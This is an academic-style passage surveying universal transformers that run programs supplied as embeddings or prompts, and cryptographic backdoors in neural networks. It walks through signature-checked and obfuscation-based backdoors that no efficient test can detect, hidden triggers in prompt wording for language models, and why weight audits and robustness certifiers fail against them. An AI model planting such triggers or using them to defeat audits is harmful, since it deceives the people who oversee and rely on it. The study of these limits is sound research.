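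The queries in layer 2 are A₁XM₁Q₂. The product M₁Q₂ doesn't depend on the input, so whoever prepares the embedding can calculate it in advance and store it in E. The same is true of every other product the target needs.

| Block of E | Contents | Where the universal transformer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q₁ and K₁ | Scores in layer 1 |
| 2 | M₁Q₂ and M₁K₂ | Scores in layer 2 |
| 3 | M₁M₂Q₃ and M₁M₂K₃ | Scores in layer 3 |
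| 4 | M₁M₂M₃ | Output |

The fixed weights are all 0 or 1. Every layer takes its queries and keys from the first block, then shifts the remaining blocks forward by one place. The first layer therefore has the same scores and attention pattern as the target's first layer. This gives the second layer the same queries and keys as the target's second layer, and so on up to the output.

For one head, the proof uses m = (L + 1) max(2d, d_in). With L = 3 and d = d_in = 4, this gives four blocks of 8 columns, or 32 in total. The last block needs only 4 columns, so 28 are enough, which matches the tighter formula 2Ld + d_in in the appendix.

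With several heads, the matrices M depend on which head the information passes through, so E needs separate products for every sequence of heads. The sufficient dimension becomes

m = 2H(H^L − 1)d/(H − 1) + H^L d_in.

For two heads and the same L, d and d_in, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 sequences of length 0, 1 or 2. Each needs 16 columns for the queries and keys of the next layer, which makes 112. The 8 full sequences need 4 columns each for the output, which brings the total to 144.

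As layers are added, the description soon becomes much longer than the model it describes. With two heads and three layers, E has 576 entries and the target has 384 weights. With ten layers, E has 81,856 entries and the target has 1,280 weights.

### Limits of the construction

Liu and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns. Even if d_in = 1 and the method is given the correct attention patterns, m must be at least H^(L/2). Roughly, the method has to get H^L coefficients right, one for each sequence of heads. It can build them only from the m² products of the embedding's m entries and the output matrix's m entries, so m² must be at least H^L. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the embedding would need at least 10^24 coordinates.

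The construction still far exceeds this bound. For two heads, ten layers and d = d_in = 1, the bound is 32 and the construction uses 5,116. Another method might compute the same outputs with different attention patterns, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether that would take fewer resources.

The main theorems cover only attention, but the proof extends exactly to residual connections and to gated feedforward blocks, which apply an activation function to one linear function of the input and multiply the result by another linear function. This extension greatly increases the sufficient dimension. Adding a 16-neuron gated block to each layer of the two-head example raises it from 144 to 1,115,152, even without residual connections. Ordinary ReLU blocks remain an open problem.

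The result doesn't hold for transformers with learned layer normalization, which rescales each vector and then applies a learned scale and bias. Most language models use some form of it. If the input X is all zeros, XE is zero for every embedding E, so the universal transformer always gives the same output, while a target with a learned bias can give any output for that input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an existing language model could imitate every other model of its size through a new embedding.

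### Random weights

The fixed weights can also be random instead of 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues prove that if they are all drawn from, for example, a normal distribution, the network is universal with probability 1 for the same m. Matching a target means solving a system of linear equations for E, which is always possible if a certain determinant, a polynomial in the fixed weights, is not zero. This determinant is 1 or −1 for the 0/1 weights, so the polynomial isn't zero everywhere and therefore vanishes only on a set of probability zero.

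The probability-1 guarantee is weaker on a real computer, because the determinant can be so close to zero that rounding errors ruin the solution. The theorem does not bound how often this happens.

The experiments test whether training can find a suitable embedding. One task is to decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The other is a chain of lookups, called hops. In each hop, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and takes the letter after it. For the last letter of "aabccabca", one hop gives b, and a second hop from that b gives c. Liu and colleagues trained the embedding and the output matrix, which the theorem keeps fixed. All other weights stayed fixed in the sparse (0/1) and random models.

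| Task | Attention only: sparse / random / fully trained | With residual connections and layer normalization: sparse / random / fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 100% / 94.4% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 93.0% |
| 1 hop | 30.2% / 29.4% / 8.4% | 100% / 96.1% / 100% |
| 2 hops | 33.2% / 30.5% / 51.8% | 100% / 85.7% / 100% |
| 3 hops | 39.2% / 32.6% / 99.5% | 100% / 92.6% / 100% |
| 4 hops | 39.4% / 35.2% / 95.6% | 100% / 89.2% / 100% |

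Random guessing scores about 20% on the hops. Training did poorly on this task in the attention-only models, the ones the main theorem covers, even though these models were large enough to be universal. The good results came mostly from layer normalization, which the theorem excludes. For two hops, adding residual connections alone raised the sparse model only to 53.8%. The experiments show that a trained embedding can achieve a lot with frozen weights, but they provide little confirmation of the theorem.

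They fit an earlier report by Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas (2024) that transformers with random internal weights can learn many algorithmic tasks when only their embedding and output layers are trained. Engineers already use a similar method, called model reprogramming, to adapt trained models to new kinds of data. In 2021, for instance, Chao-Han Huck Yang and colleagues reprogrammed speech models to classify other time series. Existing theory for reprogramming gives average error rates under assumptions about the data, whereas Liu and colleagues' guarantee is exact and covers every input but requires a universal model.

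### Running a universal machine through text

Lewandowski and colleagues, whose Llama experiment the previous section described, supply the program as text instead of as an embedding. They translate the universal machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 1,857 rules. Each rule reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end and deletes the first symbol.

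A toy Lag system with the rules 00→0, 01→1, 10→1 and 11→0 turns 1011 into 0111, then 1111, then 1110. Each step depends only on the first two symbols, so a model that applies all four rules correctly will run the system correctly on strings of any length.

The universality claim can be checked completely by testing every rule. The researchers put the entire rule set, which uses 249 symbols, into Llama's system prompt and tried each rule. They fixed the random seeds and always took the most probable token, so the model's answers were deterministic. An earlier version of the result used Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, which is no longer available, so nobody outside can repeat that check.

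For the untrained models, the researchers trained only a codebook, made up of an encoder that turns each symbol into a vector and a decoder that turns vectors back into symbols. They tested attention networks, recurrent networks and a third type that updates a small linear network as it reads, with 30 random initializations. At 64 dimensions, every run produced a codebook that got all the rules right within 20,000 training steps.

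In both versions, a program outside the model has to store the growing string and move the window along it. In a normal chat, by contrast, the model receives the whole conversation up to its context limit. No real computer has the unlimited memory that universality formally requires.

### Whether the surrounding machinery does the work

One could object that the model in these demonstrations is little more than a lookup table. Llama finds a pair of symbols in its prompt and copies the answer next to it. The outer loop handles all the memory, and a table with 1,857 rows could replace the model.

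That is also true of any universal Turing machine. The 15-state machine is a table with at most 30 rows, and its memory is on the tape. The outer loop performs the same simple steps whatever the program is, and it can't apply any rule without the model. The model and the loop together are universal, so calling Llama a universal computer is misleading unless the loop counts as part of Llama.

In the untrained models, the trained encoder can't have taken over the computation directly, since it converts one symbol at a time and every rule depends on two. The frozen network has to combine them. But the information about the rules must come from the codebook, because the random weights were fixed before any training. The codebook has plenty of room for this information, since the rule table takes about 15,000 bits and about 250 codes of 64 numbers each come to 16,000 numbers.

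Liu and colleagues' embedding is open to a similar objection, since preparing it requires multiplying the target's matrices together. This happens once, before any input arrives, much as a compiler translates a program before it runs. The embedding also handles each token separately, so the fixed attention layers have to move information between positions.

The objection is more damaging to Lewandowski and colleagues' conclusion about ability. They argue that when language models fail at reasoning or planning, the cause can't be an inherent computational limit, because some prompt would produce the right computation. But the theorem gives no useful bound on the length of that prompt or the number of passes, and the model would have to run inside their special loop. A failure in an ordinary chat could still result from the depth limits described in the previous section.

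### What the fixed weights leave out

In Liu and colleagues' sparse construction, the fixed weights are the same for every target, and everything specific to the target is in the embedding matrix E. An auditor who reads only the fixed weights learns the number of layers and heads and the dimensions, but not which model is running. The model file normally includes E, so an auditor with the whole file has it too. The danger is approving a frozen model once and then letting someone swap in a new embedding.

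When a model takes a prompt, its program may be entirely outside the weights file. If the bank's supplier delivered a well-known public language model with a long system prompt, even a perfect audit of the weights would not show how it decides on loans. The auditor would also need the prompt, any text the model retrieves, and the code that feeds the model's output back to it as input.

The counting argument from the section on approximation still applies, but to the program description given as input instead of the weights. A prompt of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 carries at most about 149,000 bits, so with everything else fixed, it can select at most 2^149,000 different behaviours.

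## Backdoors made from an embedded signature check

In the loan example, Goldwasser and colleagues call the bank's supplier Snoogle. Snoogle delivers a classifier that does well on the bank's held-out applications, then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small details of their application to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that Snoogle can do this to any classifier and that no efficient test of the classifier's answers will reveal it. In their proof, they place a signature check beside the original model and use exact embedding to turn that check into neurons.

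### Backdoors and undetectability

Let Train be an honest training algorithm, which draws labelled examples and returns a classifier h with outputs 1 (approve) and −1 (refuse). A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, also draws examples, but it returns a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ with

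‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The distance can be the number of changed coordinates or the ordinary Euclidean distance, and γ is the largest change allowed.

Undetectability is relative to a particular Train. A distinguisher is an efficient algorithm that receives a classifier from either Train or Backdoor and outputs 0 or 1. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution and every distinguisher, the probability of outputting 1 differs only negligibly between the two cases. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows. The distinguisher may be designed with full knowledge of how Backdoor works, but without the key.

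| Kind of undetectability | What the distinguisher receives |
|---|---|
| White-box | The full description of the classifier, including every weight |
| Black-box | Answers to any inputs it chooses |
| Statistic-access | Only averages over the data, such as the error rate |

If Train produces accurate classifiers, an undetectable Backdoor must as well, because otherwise measuring the accuracy would tell them apart.

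Non-replicability is a separate property that protects Snoogle's business. Suppose a customer has bought many cleaned applications and tries to make a new one without paying. The backdoor is non-replicable if this customer does at most negligibly better than someone who has the classifier but has never seen a cleaned application. The definition must compare the two because even ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that they misclassify, which anyone might find.

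The customer must produce two nearby inputs that get different answers, without reusing a purchased example. For classifiers, the published definition forbids reuse only for the second input. Read literally, the definition lets the customer win by submitting a purchased example first and its original second, so the condition should cover both inputs.

### A checksum beside the host network

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler construction that uses no cryptography. They divide the d input bits into n groups and choose a random n-bit key v. For real-valued inputs, the sign of each number serves as its bit. The checksum holds if the parity of each group i equals vᵢ. One input bit also serves as the output bit. When the checksum fails, the new network gives the host network's answer, and when it holds, a selector like the one described earlier replaces that answer with the output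 bit.

In an example with four input bits, x₁ and x₂ form one group and x₃ and x₄ form the other. Both groups of the application 0110 have parity 1, so it satisfies the checksum only if the key is 11. Each application matches exactly one of the four possible keys, so a random key matches a given application with probability 1/4.

Suppose the key is 10 and x₁ is the output bit. The checksum then holds for 0100, 0111, 1000 and 1011, and the network approves the last two. To get 0110 approved, Snoogle sets x₁ to 1, which gives 1110. Its parities are 0 and 1, both wrong, so Snoogle also flips x₂ and x₄ to get 1011.

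In general, the key matches a given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and Snoogle has to change at most n + 1 coordinates (the output bit and one more in each group) (Theorem 5.3). With n = 128 and an input of a million coordinates, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and Snoogle changes at most 129 coordinates.

The probability in the theorem is over the random choice of key, not the inputs. If every applicant submitted 0100, one of the four keys in the toy example would affect everyone and the other three would affect no one. Averaged over the keys, the affected share is 1/4 for any mix of applications. With n = 128, the average is so small that nearly every key leaves the measured accuracy unchanged.

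Testing with chosen inputs doesn't help the bank much either. Until a test input matches the key, all the answers come from the host network, so they contain no information about the key. The chance that any of q test inputs matches is at most q/2ⁿ, so the checksum backdoor is already black-box undetectable.

Anyone who reads the weights can find v and use the backdoor, and someone who knows the groups can work out v from a single cleaned application. For example, the group parities of 1011 are 1 and 0, which is the key.

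### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme removes both weaknesses. It consists of three efficient algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m. Verify uses vk to accept or reject σ as a signature for m.

The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient attacker can win the following game with more than negligible probability. The attacker receives vk and may request signatures on any messages. It wins if it produces a valid message-signature pair that it did not receive, even if the pair is only a new signature on a message that was already signed.

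Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but, given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces f(x), except with negligible probability. Leslie Lamport's 1979 scheme uses such a function to sign a one-bit message. The signer chooses two random strings a and b and publishes f(a) and f(b), then reveals a to sign 0 or b to sign 1. Anyone can check the revealed string by applying f, but forging the other signature requires inverting f. Work by Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel around 1990 led to full signature schemes from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography would fail without them.

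### The backdoor from signatures

Split the input into three parts, x = (w, y, σ), where σ has n bits, y has one bit and w is everything else. Given any model h, Snoogle runs Gen and builds

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y = 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the last n bits. It leaves w unchanged, so it changes at most n + 1 bits. By Theorem 5.4, if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.

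The input must be long enough to hold the signature. Ed25519, a common scheme, has 512-bit signatures, but a form with five 64-bit numbers has only 320 bits. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the input is longer than n + 1 bits. Their loan example would need a much longer application, perhaps with scanned documents.

### Why a differing input would be a forgery

By construction, h̃ and h can give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose an efficient algorithm A could find such an input, given all of h̃'s weights. A forger could then use A as follows.

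1. The forger receives vk and trains an ordinary model h.
2. It builds h̃ from h and vk, which doesn't require the secret key.
3. It runs A on h̃ and gets an input (w, y, σ) on which h̃ and h differ.
4. It outputs the message (w, y) and the signature σ.

This would be a valid signature for a message that nobody had signed. Since the scheme is unforgeable, A can succeed only with negligible probability.

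Black-box undetectability follows from the unforgeability of the signatures. On any input without a valid signature, h̃ and h give the same output. A distinguisher with only query access could therefore tell them apart with non-negligible probability only if it queried an input with a valid signature with non-negligible probability. A forger could then run the distinguisher, check each query with vk, and output the first valid signature.

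The same reasoning shows that h̃ is as accurate as h. If one ordinary application in a thousand contained a valid signature by accident, collecting a few thousand applications would be an effective way to forge signatures.

For non-replicability, suppose a customer who has bought many signed applications produces a new pair of nearby inputs that get different answers. Neither input can contain a valid signature, since that would also be a forgery, so the customer has found an ordinary adversarial example of h.

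The customer could have done this without buying anything, by generating their own signing and verification keys, putting their verification key into the classifier in place of Snoogle's, and signing as many applications as they liked. The same method would then give them a pair with no valid signature that also works against Snoogle's original classifier. So the purchased examples don't help the customer make new ones.

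Unlike the checksum, signatures protect against people who have seen signed examples or the weights. Someone who reads the weights of h̃ can learn vk and see exactly what condition activates the backdoor, but still be unable to produce an input that meets it. Against a bank that can only query the model, signatures protect no better than the checksum.

### Where universality enters

Theorem 5.4 applies to any model, not just neural networks, because h̃ can be an ordinary program that calls Verify and then either calls h or returns the chosen answer. But the bank ordered a neural network and would notice a file that contained a separate signature-checking program.

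Universality fills this gap, because exact embedding (their Lemma 3.2) turns the circuit for Verify into perceptrons. The resulting network is as deep as the circuit, however, so a direct translation of a signature check may be much deeper than the host network.

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the extra depth by extending the signature with a transcript of its verification, which lists the output of every gate in the circuit. The network can then check all the gates at once, testing whether each listed output is correct for that gate's inputs, instead of calculating the outputs one after another.

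For an AND gate with inputs a and b and listed output c, the combinations 000, 010, 100 and 111 are correct and the other four are not. A separate threshold neuron can detect each incorrect combination. A single neuron in the next layer then accepts if none of these detectors is on and the listed output of the circuit's last gate is 1. The check takes two layers, however deep the original circuit was. Supplying the transcript doesn't make forgery easier, because the message and the old signature determine every bit of it.

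This leads to Theorem 5.5. There is a fixed number c such that any network of depth d with a long enough input can be turned into a network of depth max(c, d) with a non-replicable backdoor, so a network that already has at least c layers gets no deeper.

The drawback is a longer signature, which leaves less of the input for everything else. If verification takes a million gates, the transcript has a million bits, and the input must have room for all of them. In the theorem's bound of n + 1 changes, n is the length of this longer signature, so activating the backdoor may also require changing many more bits.

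### A network meant to look natural

A network translated gate by gate from a signature program might look odd next to a trained one, so Goldwasser and colleagues describe a more compact check in an appendix. It is based on a signature scheme by David Cash, Dennis Hofheinz, Eike Kiltz and Chris Peikert. The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

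In this scheme, the message m and the signature σ are lists of bits. The signature is valid if the products of message bits with signature bits satisfy a set of linear equations modulo q. The check takes four layers.

| Layer | Neurons | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold | The product of every message bit with every signature bit |
| 2 | Sine | For each equation, sin(πz/q), where z is the left side minus the right side |
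| 3 | Threshold | Whether each sine is close enough to 0 |
| 4 | Threshold | The AND of all the tests |

Sine neurons suit modular arithmetic because sin(πz/q) is 0 exactly when z is a multiple of q. For example, let q = 8, take the equation 2m₁σ₁ + m₁σ₂ + 4m₂σ₂ = 1, and let z be the left side minus the right. If m = 10 and σ = 01, the left side is 1, so z = 0 and the sine is 0. If m = 11 and σ is unchanged, the left side is 5, so z = 4 and the sine is 1. A real scheme has many equations and far more bits. The third layer can allow some error because forgers can't find even approximate solutions.

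The whole backdoored network then has depth max(d, 4). The first layer is wide, since multiplying each of 1,000 message bits by each of 1,000 signature bits gives a million products.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that this network "looks like" a naturally trained one, but they could not make that precise, and they do not prove that it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because a block of sine neurons or a layer that multiplies a million pairs of bits would stand out in an ordinary ReLU network.

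### What the theorems leave open

The signature backdoor has no proven protection against someone who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a person with the model may be able to detect that it has a backdoor. An engineer who recognised the signature check could also disconnect it and keep the host network, even without having seen the backdoor in use. Goldwasser and colleagues' other constructions, for networks with random features, are hidden from someone who reads the weights, but they are replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can backdoor every other input.

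The theorems also need a dishonest trainer who adds the circuit on purpose, so they give no reason to expect one from Train.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) reports backdoors in language models that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights, although such a defender may still be able to detect them.

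### Consequences for certifying robustness

A classifier counts as robust here if small changes to realistic inputs don't change its decision. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust on every possible input. Any other classifier approves some application and refuses another, and changing the first into the second one bit at a time must change the decision at some step.

Suppose Train always returns robust classifiers, and a bank has an efficient certifier that uses only queries, passes every robust classifier and fails every other one. The certifier would pass the classifiers from Train but fail those from Backdoor, because Snoogle can reverse their answer on any application by changing at most n + 1 bits. It would therefore be a black-box distinguisher, which Theorem 5.4 rules out. So whatever the training method, any efficient certifier that uses only queries must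 pass some backdoored classifiers or fail some robust ones.

The argument doesn't cover certifiers that read the weights, such as the automatic check on provably robust networks in the section on approximation. A sound check of that kind won't certify Snoogle's classifier. A similar argument for these certifiers would need a white-box undetectable backdoor.

The signature backdoor undermines a common robustness test, which uses the weights to search for adversarial examples and treats the classifier as robust if the search finds none. Even with the weights, an efficient search will not find a signed input, because that would require forging a signature. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is robust.

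Signatures can also make a classifier more robust. In 2020 Sanjam Garg, Somesh Jha, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody described learning tasks in which genuine inputs come with signatures that the classifier checks. Adversarial examples still exist for these classifiers, but no efficient attacker can find them.

### An earlier case: decryption in two layers

Klivans and Sherstov (2006) used the two-layer decryption network from earlier sections for a different purpose. In *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, they studied whether an efficient algorithm can learn the AND of several threshold neurons from examples.

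They built on an argument by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires a secret key. Anyone can therefore collect as many labelled examples of the decryption function as they like by encrypting random bits. If an algorithm could learn from these examples to predict new labels noticeably better than chance, it would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure and a class of networks can compute decryption, no efficient algorithm can learn that class.

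They used two encryption schemes by Oded Regev. In one of them, the secret key s is a list of n whole numbers modulo a prime p. An encrypted bit is a list a of n numbers and one more number b. Decryption computes b − a·s modulo p and gives 0 if the result is closer to 0, or 1 if it is closer to p/2. For example, if p = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (4, 2), then a·s is 22, which is 5 modulo 17. If b = 6, the result is 1, which decrypts to 0, and if b = 14, the result is 9, which decrypts to 1.

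A threshold network can do this in two layers. For a fixed key, the correct answer depends on S, a weighted sum of the ciphertext bits with fixed whole-number weights. As S increases, the answer switches between 0 and 1 about twice in every p steps. The network can have one hidden neuron for each switch, with output weights that alternate between 1 and −1, which is the same method that computes parity by counting. With n = 256 and 17 bits per number, there are at most about 8,700 switches.

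In the journal version, *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov instead use an AND of n log p tests, which is 4,352 tests for the same numbers. Each test checks that S lies outside one of the intervals with the wrong answer. The test squares S, so the network needs the products of pairs of ciphertext bits as extra inputs. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reuses the construction with n log p + 2 hidden gates and an expanded input, which would have about 38 million coordinates for these numbers.

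Klivans and Sherstov conclude that an efficient algorithm for learning polynomial-size threshold networks of depth 2 would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this result is only as strong as the assumption that these problems are hard, and depends on the distribution of examples that the encryption scheme generates.

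A backdoor built on decryption has a serious drawback, because its weights contain the secret key. In Klivans and Sherstov's formula for S, the weight on the lowest bit of each number in a equals the matching number in s, apart from its sign. A signature check contains only the public key, so Snoogle can deliver the whole network without revealing its secret key.

### Watermarks and access control

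The owner of a model can use the same mechanism to protect it. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested three such uses with the image classifier ResNet-18 on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

To watermark a classifier, the owner picks 100 images and assigns them wrong labels, using a secret key. The classifier gives these labels only when a valid signature accompanies the image, so an auditor who holds the signatures can show who owns the model. To authenticate users, the classifier gives its real answers only to users with a valid key and scrambled answers to everyone else. To track usage, the owner gives each of 100 customers a copy with its own set of wrong labels and can then trace a leaked copy.

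| Use | What the figures measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Accuracy on the owner's labels, with and without valid signatures | 100% / 14% | 100% / 0% |
| User authentication | Ordinary accuracy, with and without a valid key | 92.26% / 9.91% | 80.11% / 0.09% |
| Usage tracking | Accuracy on the copy's own labels and, on average, on other customers' labels | 100% / 10.04% | 100% / 0.10% |

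With authentication, a model's accuracy drops to about the level of random guessing when it is used without a valid key. In the tracking test, the highest accuracy of any copy on another customer's labels was 23% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet, so 100 images were enough to tell the copies apart.

Ngo and colleagues also tested the harmful version, in which a valid signature hidden in an image reduced accuracy to about 1%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, enough for the 512 bits of an Ed25519 signature but too few for the roughly 19,000 bits of a signature from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture was slow, and processing took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 alone.

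In all these tests, the signature check is a separate program that runs beside the network. Ngo and colleagues did not compile it into weights, so the results don't show how many neurons an embedded check would need. A separate check also protects only against people who can send queries but can't access the files, since a thief with the files could delete the checking program and keep the classifier. Ngo and colleagues add that the watermark doesn't stop anyone from training a new model on the classifier's answers. They suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring authentication, but their authentication system asks users to submit their secret signing key. Having users sign each request themselves would be safer, because they could keep the key private.

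## Hiding a computation from a reader of the weights

Embedding a computation exactly in a network doesn't disguise it. An engineer who traced the connections in Snoogle's classifier would find that the signature check is a block of neurons that runs beside the host and joins it only at a selector.

To get past that engineer, Snoogle needs a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights. Researchers have found two ways to build one, either by obfuscating the embedded circuit or by embedding no circuit and tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

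### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Ideally, the new program would reveal nothing that a reader couldn't learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and they proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An efficient algorithm is an indistinguishability obfuscator for circuits if it meets two conditions.

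- The obfuscated circuit computes the same function as the original.
- If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than negligible advantage.

For example, the eight-gate circuit for the parity of x, y and z combines x and y first, while another eight-gate circuit for the same function combines y and z first. After obfuscation, no efficient test can determine which of the two was the original. The definition does not require this for two circuits that differ on even one input.

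Cryptographers have proposed several obfuscators, some of which turned out to be wrong (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021, *Spoofing Generalization*). In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction that is secure under four previously studied assumptions. Two concern noisy linear equations, one concerns a type of algebraic group, and one concerns very simple pseudorandom generators.

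### A branch that never opens

Snoogle can't hide the signature backdoor from the previous section just by obfuscating it. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) only guarantees that two circuits look alike if they give the same output on every input, and the backdoored and honest circuits differ on signed inputs, even if nobody else can find those inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation and judged that iO is too weak to give white-box undetectability.

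Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem with a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function G that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions exist. Snoogle picks a secret seed s\* and writes the value G(s\*) into the circuit. The circuit applies G to certain bits of its input and activates the backdoor branch if the result equals the stored value.

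The proof compares three circuits.

| Circuit | Condition for opening the branch | Does it ever open? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | There is no branch | No |
| Intermediate | G(input bits) = r, for a random string r of 2λ bits | Almost certainly not |
| Backdoored | G(input bits) = G(s\*) | Yes, for anyone who knows s\* |

There are 2^(2λ) strings of 2λ bits but only 2^λ seeds, so a random r is an output of G with probability at most 2^−λ, which is negligible. If r is not an output of G, the branch in the intermediate circuit never opens, and the circuit computes exactly the same function as the honest one. By the definition of iO, no efficient test can then tell their obfuscated versions apart. (The two circuits must have the same size, so the honest one has to include enough idle gates to match.)

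The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in the stored string. If an efficient test could distinguish their obfuscated versions, anyone could use it to break G. Given a string that is either random or an output of G, they would write it into the circuit, obfuscate the circuit and run the test. Since no efficient method can break G, no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated honest circuit from the obfuscated backdoored one.

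Kalavasis and colleagues explain that the branch would be detectable if it opened for the solution to a fixed hard puzzle, such as an assignment that makes a long logical formula true. Undetectability means that every efficient test must fail, and for any fixed formula with a solution, there is an efficient test with that solution written into it. The random seed avoids this problem because no test can contain it in advance.

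Anyone who sees one activated input learns s\*, so Kalavasis and colleagues make the backdoor non-replicable by having the branch also check a signature on the rest of the input. They say this requires obfuscation, because otherwise a reader of the network could see the secret signing key. But the circuit they describe contains only the public key and G(s\*), so the signatures alone seem enough to make the backdoor non-replicable, though hiding the branch does require obfuscation.

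### From network to circuit and back

Kalavasis and colleagues apply this to neural networks by using the conversions between networks and circuits in both directions.

1. The firm trains a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1.
2. It converts the network into a circuit that reads the first k binary digits of each input.
3. A dishonest firm adds the branch. The first k′ digits of each input serve as the message to sign, and the remaining k − k′ digits hold the seed and the signature. When the branch opens, the circuit outputs a fixed value, such as approval.
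4. The firm obfuscates the circuit.
5. It converts the obfuscated circuit back into a ReLU network.

An honest firm skips step 3. Step 5 is efficient and is the same for both firms, so any test that could distinguish the final networks could also distinguish the obfuscated circuits. If one-way functions and iO exist, the backdoor is therefore both white-box undetectable and non-replicable (Theorem 4.2). The theorem covers every Lipschitz network, however it was trained.

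Suppose an application has 100 inputs, with k′ = 10 and k = 20. The lower digits then provide 1,000 bits, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. Activating the backdoor changes each input by less than 0.001.

The theorem for converting a circuit into a network, as stated, doesn't cover the backdoored circuit in step 5, because that circuit can give opposite outputs on neighbouring inputs, like the password check on the last digits mentioned earlier. This problem doesn't arise if every input has exactly k binary digits, since steep ReLU neurons can then extract each digit exactly.

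Text has no low-order digits to alter, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume that bits can be hidden in the wording of a prompt, for example in its pattern of typos. When the hidden bits contain the seed, a second, malicious model supplies the output. This version does not use a signature, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

### The honest obfuscated pipeline

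The theorem compares an obfuscated honest network with an obfuscated backdoored one. It doesn't imply that either looks like an ordinarily trained network. Kalavasis and colleagues call their baseline the honest obfuscated pipeline, and argue that firms have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. These motives are plausible, but obfuscation can't protect anything the model's answers already reveal. A bank worried about backdoors could also refuse an obfuscated model.

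The bank would easily recognise such a network. By the estimate in the section on circuits, a fully connected network with a million 16-bit weights becomes a circuit of well over two billion gates. Obfuscation makes the circuit even larger, and step 5 then turns it back into neurons. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe constructions based on iO as far from practical and call the honest models in this pipeline contrived. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions are purely theoretical, and leave open whether a weaker tool than iO would be enough.

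So the result matters mainly as a limit on auditing. If buyers come to accept obfuscated models and iO becomes practical, no efficient inspection of the weights can rule out a backdoor of this kind.

### Models that only seem to generalize

Moitra and colleagues had already used iO to hide a much larger defect. In their setting, a firm publishes its training data along with a model that fits the data perfectly. With probability one half, the model is also perfect on all other valid inputs. Otherwise, its accuracy on new inputs is 50%, no better than chance. They prove that if iO and a suitable signature scheme exist, no efficient algorithm given the training data and the model's code can tell the two cases apart with more than 67% accuracy.

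Each valid input contains a signature, so an outsider can check whether an input is valid but can't produce new valid inputs. If an outsider could tell apart two obfuscated programs that differ only on inputs with a particular signature, they could forge that signature. They would recover it one bit at a time, by writing programs whose behaviour on those inputs depends on each bit in turn. An outsider therefore can't tell how the program behaves on any input that contains a signature they haven't seen.

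A second theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it requires the firm to have more computing time than the tester. If the tester's running time is limited to n^c for some fixed c, a firm with a larger polynomial time limit can always produce such a model.

This defect is easy to detect with fresh data because the bad model is wrong on half of it, whereas a backdoor affects too few ordinary inputs to be found this way. The result is more relevant to theories of generalization, many of which try to bound a network's error on new data with a formula based on its weights. If the assumptions hold, no efficiently computable formula can do this for every network.

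### A backdoor in the random numbers

The other approach leaves the training program alone and changes only the random numbers it starts with. Goldwasser and colleagues apply it to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, in which neuron i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

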